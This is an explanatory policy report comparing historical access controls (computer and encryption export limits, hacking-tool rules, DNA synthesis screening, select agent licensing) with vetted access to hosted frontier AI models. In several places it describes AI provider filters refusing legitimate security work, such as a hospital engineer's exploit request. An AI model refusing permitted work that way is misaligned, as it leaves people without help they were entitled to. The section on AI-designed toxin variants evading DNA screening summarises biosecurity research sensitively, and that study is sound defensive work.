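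In the 1980s, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore wanted to buy a Cray X-MP supercomputer with two processors. The US government refused, but in 1987 it agreed to the sale of a single-processor model to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, under strict conditions. The next year, India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build its own supercomputers. In 1991 the centre presented the PARAM 8000, which linked 64 processors from the British company Inmos. Its theoretical top speed, about a billion calculations a second, was several times that of the Cray in New Delhi, though programmers found it hard to keep all 64 processors working at once.

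The refusal backfired only in part, despite how Indians often tell the story. Other Indian laboratories were experimenting with linked processors before the new centre existed, so India would probably have built something similar anyway, perhaps later and with less money. But the refusal did give politicians a reason to pay for it. The limits also did not keep India from nuclear weapons, which it had first tested in 1974, and the first American bombs were built before electronic supercomputers existed.

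The controls became less effective because ordinary computers kept getting faster. From 1996, the United States required a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in countries such as India, Russia and China. By early 2002, officials had raised the threshold 27-fold to 190,000 MTOPS, mostly to follow the market. Engineers had also learned to build powerful machines by connecting many cheap ones, none of which needed a licence.

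The 1996 rules set a lower threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and left sellers to judge which buyers were military. Some sellers misjudged their buyers or did not check them carefully. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine.

A hosting provider avoids much of this trouble because the machine and its logs are in its own data centre, so it doesn't need to post guards at a customer's site. The history applies more directly to exports of AI chips. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade China's fastest supercomputer, and in June 2016 China took first place in the world ranking with a machine built on processors of its own design. As in India, the work had started before the refusal, so the refusal doesn't fully explain the result.

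### Encryption, a technology that fits in a book

An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon for most of the 1990s. Companies could sell it freely at home, but mass-market software for export generally had keys of no more than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for foreigners.

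In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers that were mostly idle. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A key of that length has 65,536 times as many possibilities as the 40-bit key in the export version. The rule therefore left foreign customers, and Americans who dealt with them, exposed to eavesdropping by anyone with modest equipment.

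US export controls did little to keep strong encryption from foreigners. The methods were published, and a personal computer could run them. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, took it to Europe and scanned it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Foreigners, including criminals, could use these products instead, so American software companies lost sales.

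The rule also faced a constitutional challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge agreed that source code is a form of speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the licensing system was constitutional.

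In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. The old limits on strength still left some web users vulnerable 15 years later. In March 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the deliberately weak encryption made for export, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using it.

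Bernstein's argument would help a developer who wants to publish a model more than one who hosts it, because a hosting provider publishes no code. But it might not help the publisher much, because the panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way.

### Controls on hacking tools that caught defenders

Export controls returned to software in December 2013, when the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, added tools for making and operating "intrusion software" to their control list. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also described tools that security testers routinely use.

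In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed an American version and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Security researchers feared they would need a licence to send a foreign software maker proof of a flaw in its product, or to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of legal uncertainty. The department dropped its draft, and negotiators reopened the international text. In December 2017 they exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

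In November 2021, the department put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on a list of firms to which Americans may not export without a licence. The listing required evidence about one company's conduct, but no definition of a hacking tool. The Wassenaar negotiators had faced the same problem that an AI provider faces when a hospital engineer asks for an exploit, because security testers and attackers need the same tools. A provider can learn from a mistaken refusal within days and adjust its filter, but the 41 governments took four years to correct their agreement.

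### How the cases compare

The last row describes the strongest hosted AI models, for comparison.

| Technology | Did the supplier keep it? | How soon did others match it? | How visible was misuse? | How large was legitimate demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Yes, until Khan copied the designs | Pakistan in under 28 months with stolen designs; over a dozen countries through their own work, mostly over many years | Partly: plants are hard to hide, but Khan's exports went unnoticed for years | Small: operators of nuclear power stations |
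| GPS | Yes, but anyone could receive the signal | Corrections cancelled most of the degradation within a few years | Hardly at all | Over 4 million users by 2000 |
| Satellite images | Yes, though buyers could copy the pictures | About six years for one-metre images | Partly: the seller sees the order but not its purpose | Moderate: governments, mapmakers, farmers, the press |
| Supercomputers | No, but guards and logs went with them | About four years in India | Fairly, until clusters of cheap machines replaced them | Small at first, then most large businesses |
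| Encryption | No | At once | Hardly at all | Nearly everyone on the internet |
| Hosted frontier AI | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | About five to seven months for Mythos-level simulated attacks | Partly: the provider sees requests but often not their purpose | Very large |

Five well-known cases can't establish a general law, and historians remember controls that caused a quarrel better than those that quietly worked. But legitimate demand seems to have had a large effect on how long controls lasted. Boat owners, computer makers and software companies all lost something under the controls and had the means to complain. Power companies had less reason to object to Urenco's secrecy because they wanted fuel, not centrifuges. A supplier can keep a technology to itself for longer if it sells the useful product without much loss of quality.

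### Is AI like cryptography?

The 2018 report that named central access licensing used cryptography as a warning for AI. It noted that both technologies are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. Governments might therefore try to apply the same controls to AI, and the report advised them to avoid these controls or adopt them only with great caution.

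A hosted frontier model differs from encryption in two of these respects. First, customers can get the full benefit of a model's answers without holding the model. Encryption had to be in the user's hands, because a provider that encrypts a message for the user can read it, so the government could offer foreigners only a weaker product, not controlled access to strong encryption. Second, a model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of scarce processors to run, whereas a strong encryption method is short enough that protesters in the 1990s printed one on T-shirts.

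This reply is convincing for a model that nobody else can match, but it weakens as hardware improves and developers get the same ability out of smaller models. If the number of processors needed for a given skill halved every year, then in five years matching a model that needs 35 today would take about one, and a rule that relied on scarce chips would be as hard to enforce as a limit on key length. The reply also applies only to the hosted copy. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, people whom the provider refuses can use that instead. Foreign manufacturers were in much the same position in the mid-1990s, when they generally could not buy strong encryption off the shelf from American companies but could get it from others.

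The report's other two similarities between AI and encryption hold regardless of who has the weights. AI has as many legitimate uses as encryption, and withholding a protective tool can harm the people it would have protected. The 40-bit limit exposed ordinary customers to eavesdroppers, and a filter that blocks a hospital engineer from getting an exploit may leave the hospital unsure whether its update worked. Vetted access can reduce this harm, which a fixed limit on key length could not do, but only for the engineers it reaches.

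## What has biology learned from screening customers and vetting laboratories?

Companies that make DNA to order have checked their customers' requests since the 2000s. Like the provider of a hosted model, they keep the equipment, supply only what it produces, and can refuse an order that looks dangerous. The US government also licenses the laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and vets the people who handle them. Researchers have tested how easily a buyer can get past the DNA companies' checks and estimated how much the laboratory licensing and vetting system costs.

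### Ordering a gene

DNA stores instructions, such as how to build a protein, in the order of four chemical units called nucleotides. A scientist who wants to study a protein sends its DNA sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships a vial within days, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes. Before making the DNA, the supplier checks the order and the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The supplier also considers whether the customer and their institution are genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible, since an Ebola gene is an ordinary purchase for a vaccine laboratory but a strange one for a company with no laboratory.

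Government lists of dangerous organisms do not specify sequences, so the industry had to work out which stretches of DNA matter. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of suppliers founded in 2009, maintains a shared database and a common screening protocol. In 2025 it created a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, to build agreement among a wider range of experts on what screening software should catch. AI providers, by contrast, still mostly decide for themselves which biology questions to block.

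Attackers are even rarer among DNA customers than among AI users. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins (Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). Nearly every flag therefore concerns an honest customer, for the same reason that most flags on an AI service do. Screening software also flags harmless sequences simply because they come from a regulated organism, according to *Beyond sequence similarity*, which calls the software a cautious "rule-out test" meant to confirm that an order is safe. A DNA supplier can handle these false alarms more easily than an AI provider, because a customer who expects a parcel next week may not notice an extra day of review.

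### The least careful supplier

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote the first screening software for suppliers a few years later. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This estimate measures capacity, not the share of suppliers that screen, and someone who expects to fail a check can look for a supplier outside the group.

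IGSC membership also doesn't guarantee that a supplier's checks work. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus's genome. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members (92%) and 24 of the 25 non-members (96%), a difference that means nothing with so few firms. A news account carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center identifies the testers as researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

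The test is strong evidence that customer checks were weak, because a careful look at the buyer should have raised questions. It is weaker evidence about how close a real attacker could get to making a virus, because turning DNA fragments into one takes skills that the test did not examine.

Screening also puts careful suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. If checks add $5 to the cost of a $100 order, a supplier that skips them can charge 5% less and deliver sooner. This is why large American suppliers have asked for a law that binds all their competitors, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

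In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out what the funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and honest customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. They also want enough secrecy that a criminal cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

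The secrecy matters because even with a 90% success rate, about four of 38 suppliers would still fail. A criminal who knew which four could go straight to one of them, while one who had to guess would have a 90% chance of being refused on the first attempt. If suppliers report refusals, the FBI may then investigate. Leading AI models have far fewer providers, which makes it easier to agree on a common standard, but anyone those providers refuse can still use an open-weight model.

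### From a promise to a tested system

The United States first used its research budget to spread screening. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

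The new policy requires much more proof. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening systems and verify that they meet them, and that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders to check whether the screening works. A scientist who buys from a supplier not on the list can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

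A public list of approved suppliers helps honest buyers choose one, but it also reveals which suppliers have not been verified. The secrecy Monrad and colleagues want is therefore hard to combine with the published criteria that make a licensing system fair. One compromise is to publish the standard and the names of the suppliers that meet it, but not the test results.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news story in *Science*, quotes three biosecurity specialists who welcomed the policy but criticised its reach. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that the rules cover only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it, and wanted more spending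 on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Congress could extend the rules to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026. It would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027.

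| Measure | Who has to follow it | Who checks the screening | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers | Mostly the suppliers themselves | Replaced |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | The suppliers themselves | Published October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers and makers of DNA machines | Public authorities | Proposed December 2025 |
| US policy, 2026 | Federally funded buyers | NIST | In full force from October 2027 |
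| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers to US customers | Auditors and testers | Introduced February 2026 |

A country with a large market can get foreign companies to follow its rules without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening because they want American customers. The same incentive could influence AI providers that sell worldwide, but it would not affect a developer that gives its weights away.

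AI companies also support a law requiring DNA synthesis screening. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have good reason to support it, because someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still has to obtain the DNA. A check at that point works whether the instructions came from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook. It also shifts some of the cost of preventing misuse from AI companies to DNA companies.

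### Proteins that the software did not recognise

AI can also weaken screening itself. Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes and do the same job. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to test whether freely available AI design tools could produce such proteins. The results appeared in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

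Researchers used AI to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and ran them through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The software caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. After most of the software makers updated their products, the average detection rate across tools was 72%. The difference between these figures does not show how much detection improved, because the first is for a single tool and the second is an average.

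Many of the variants would probably not have worked as toxins, so the share of plausible variants that the software caught is a more useful figure. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, put that share at 97% after the updates. A computer model judged which variants were plausible, and nobody made any of the proteins. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins, suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and differ enough to escape the updated software.

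Fixing the screening software went far more smoothly than the repairs in Project Glasswing. The researchers privately told the software makers about the problem, who fixed their tools before the researchers published their findings. A handful of companies write screening software for many suppliers, so a few updates protected a large part of the industry. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic had to report its findings to hundreds of separate projects.

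In July 2026 largely the same team published a follow-up on shorter pieces of DNA, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut the genes for 5,505 redesigned proteins into about 700,000 fragments, added fragments of harmless proteins, and gave them all to four screening tools. They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines hits and errors in one number:

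(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly, FP is the number of harmless sequences it flags, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that labels 90% of each correctly scores 0.8, and one that labels 75% of each correctly scores 0.5.

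Two of the four tools worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length in the new American policy. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Wittmann and colleagues found the results reassuring, while *Compounding asymmetries* cites them as evidence that detecting fragments remains a significant challenge. The results fit both readings because the best tools did well but a supplier may be using one of the others, which is a good argument for having NIST test each tool.

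The follow-up included only designs that at least three of the four tools had recognised when whole. It therefore shows that cutting up a known threat does not hide it well, but it did not test the designs that the tools had already missed. Several of the authors also work for companies that make the software or sell DNA, though they acknowledge the main weakness of comparing orders with known sequences, which will stop working if design tools learn to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. A replacement would have to predict what a sequence does, and no such system is ready for use. For short fragments, the authors expect that suppliers will also need to know who the customer is and what else they have ordered, and AI providers face the same problem with hacking requests.

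### A DNA machine on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which saves days of waiting and keeps confidential designs in the building. It also removes the supplier who would have checked each order, much as downloading a model's weights removes the provider.

The maker of such a machine still has some control, because it sells the device and can design its software. The 2026 policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like the proposed licences for AI chips, this works only if the owner cannot tamper with the device. Unlike a meter on a chip, however, the screening system checks what the owner is making.

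The policy exempts machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require them to. If laboratories replaced 10% of their remaining unscreened machines each year, 59% of the original machines would still be in use after five years. Downloaded copies of AI models can also stay in use after new rules take effect, and they never wear out.

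Monrad and colleagues think it is necessary to secure these machines, but they know of nobody who works on the problem full-time. They also warn that scientists have become better at assembling long sequences from short pieces, so checking whole genes is not enough on its own. They say screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they might give it lower priority.

### Licensed laboratories and vetted people

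The United States controls possession of the most dangerous germs as well as their supply. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Congress responded with rules on transferring such germs. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who keeps or uses them.

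The US select agent rules cover about 60 listed pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register with the health or agriculture department, state which agents it holds, where and for what work, and undergo inspections. Each person with access must pass an FBI check of their fingerprints and their criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and must renew the approval every three years. Since 2012, employers have also had to assess the reliability of staff who handle the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus. A hospital that finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not need to register, but must report the finding and then destroy or transfer the anthrax, normally within seven days.

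Harris would have struggled to pass these checks. The anthrax letters are a harder case, because the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked on anthrax for years with full permission. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a records check would have helped little. Licensing also doesn't prevent mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its registered laboratories had been sending out live anthrax for years, believing the samples were dead.

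In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much the tighter rules had hindered research. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control. The number of papers and authors grew, though many scientists had expected the field to shrink. More institutions collaborated, and work did not become concentrated in a few places. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research grants.

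The rules probably caused some of that increase, since guards, inspections, records and delays all cost money, but the study can't show how much. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, at about the same time as it tightened the rules, and a sudden rise in funding often produces less research per dollar. If a field produces ten papers from $1 million and then 30 papers from $10 million, its output triples but its papers per million dollars fall from ten to three. Some of the new money also went into things that do not quickly lead to papers, such as secure buildings and vaccine development. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their quality, and the study did not estimate how many attacks or thefts the rules prevented.

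An AI provider that vets users does not need to build sealed rooms, so its costs should be lower. But the select agent system covers only a few hundred organisations, and its FBI checks and site inspections would be hard to extend to the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic had in mind for its strongest hacking tools.

The rules do give scientists a clear list, so they can look up whether a germ is covered. In July 2026 the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk biological research that relies more on judgement. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the head of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, who said some categories of research were too risky to pursue and that institutions would be accountable for assessing the rest. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*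 (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would confuse researchers. A list is easier to follow but misses any danger not yet on it, which is also how AI-designed proteins got past the screening software.

### Who may read the dangerous details?

The Microsoft team had to decide what to publish about a weakness they had only partly repaired. Other scientists needed the data to check the work and improve the software, but the data could also help someone defeat it. The team published the main findings in *Science* and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, to share with people it approves.

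IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, from summaries up to working software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that restricts how they use and share what they receive. Microsoft provided money to keep the service running. The plan also covers releasing material that stops being dangerous and handing the job to another organisation if IBBIS closes. The 2026 follow-up study used IBBIS in the same way.

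AI providers could copy much of this. IBBIS doesn't sell screening software or DNA, so it gains nothing by turning away a competitor of Microsoft. One of its staff helped write the 2025 paper, so it isn't a complete outsider, but it has much less of a stake in the decisions than a company that vets its own customers. Unlike hosted access, the scheme gives approved readers the files, so IBBIS has to trust them to keep their promise.

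### Controlled access to biological AI models

The design tools in the Microsoft study were open, as most such tools are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, under controlled access. People could use it only through a website, which limited them to a small number of predictions a day and barred commercial use of the results. Many scientists protested that *Nature* had published the work without the code, so nobody could fully check it. A start-up released a comparable model in September. In November DeepMind gave academics the code and, on request, the weights, and within days an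 MIT team published a rival that anyone could use, even commercially. The restriction had lasted about six months, similar to Mythos Preview's head start. It also had a commercial purpose, since DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs.

Other developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from all kinds of life, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This use control still works after publication, but only until someone trains the model further. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that general-purpose AI may help users restore abilities that developers removed, or approximate restricted tools using published papers and open software. If so, controls on a specialised biological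 model will depend partly on how well the providers of general-purpose models control theirs.

Some developers now run biological models as hosted services, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes as a middle way between open and closed models. General AI companies have added vetting. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI announced a programme that would offer a less restricted model to approved customers in biodefence and the life sciences. A provider could accept a laboratory's select agent registration as evidence of a real need, much as Anthropic accepts accreditation from penetration testers. That would help a laboratory studying Ebola, but not the many biologists who don't work with select agents.

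Some proposals would restrict access to biological data, while others would expand it. In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues suggested in *Science* that governments sort data into "Biosecurity Data Levels" and restrict the small share that would most help a model learn to design dangerous pathogens. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access as a way to connect American biological data collections, which are now separate and do not work together. Some owners of sensitive data will share it under conditions but would never publish it, so controlled access can give researchers more data than they have now.

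Many biological models come from university laboratories, but universities are poorly placed to offer controlled access to them. Hosting a model requires computers, security and someone to review applications for years after the grant has ended. Promotion committees now reward scientists for publishing code and weights, but few give credit for limiting a model to vetted users. Unless a funder or a shared host takes on the hosting and vetting, the easiest options for a laboratory worried about its model are to publish it anyway or keep it private.
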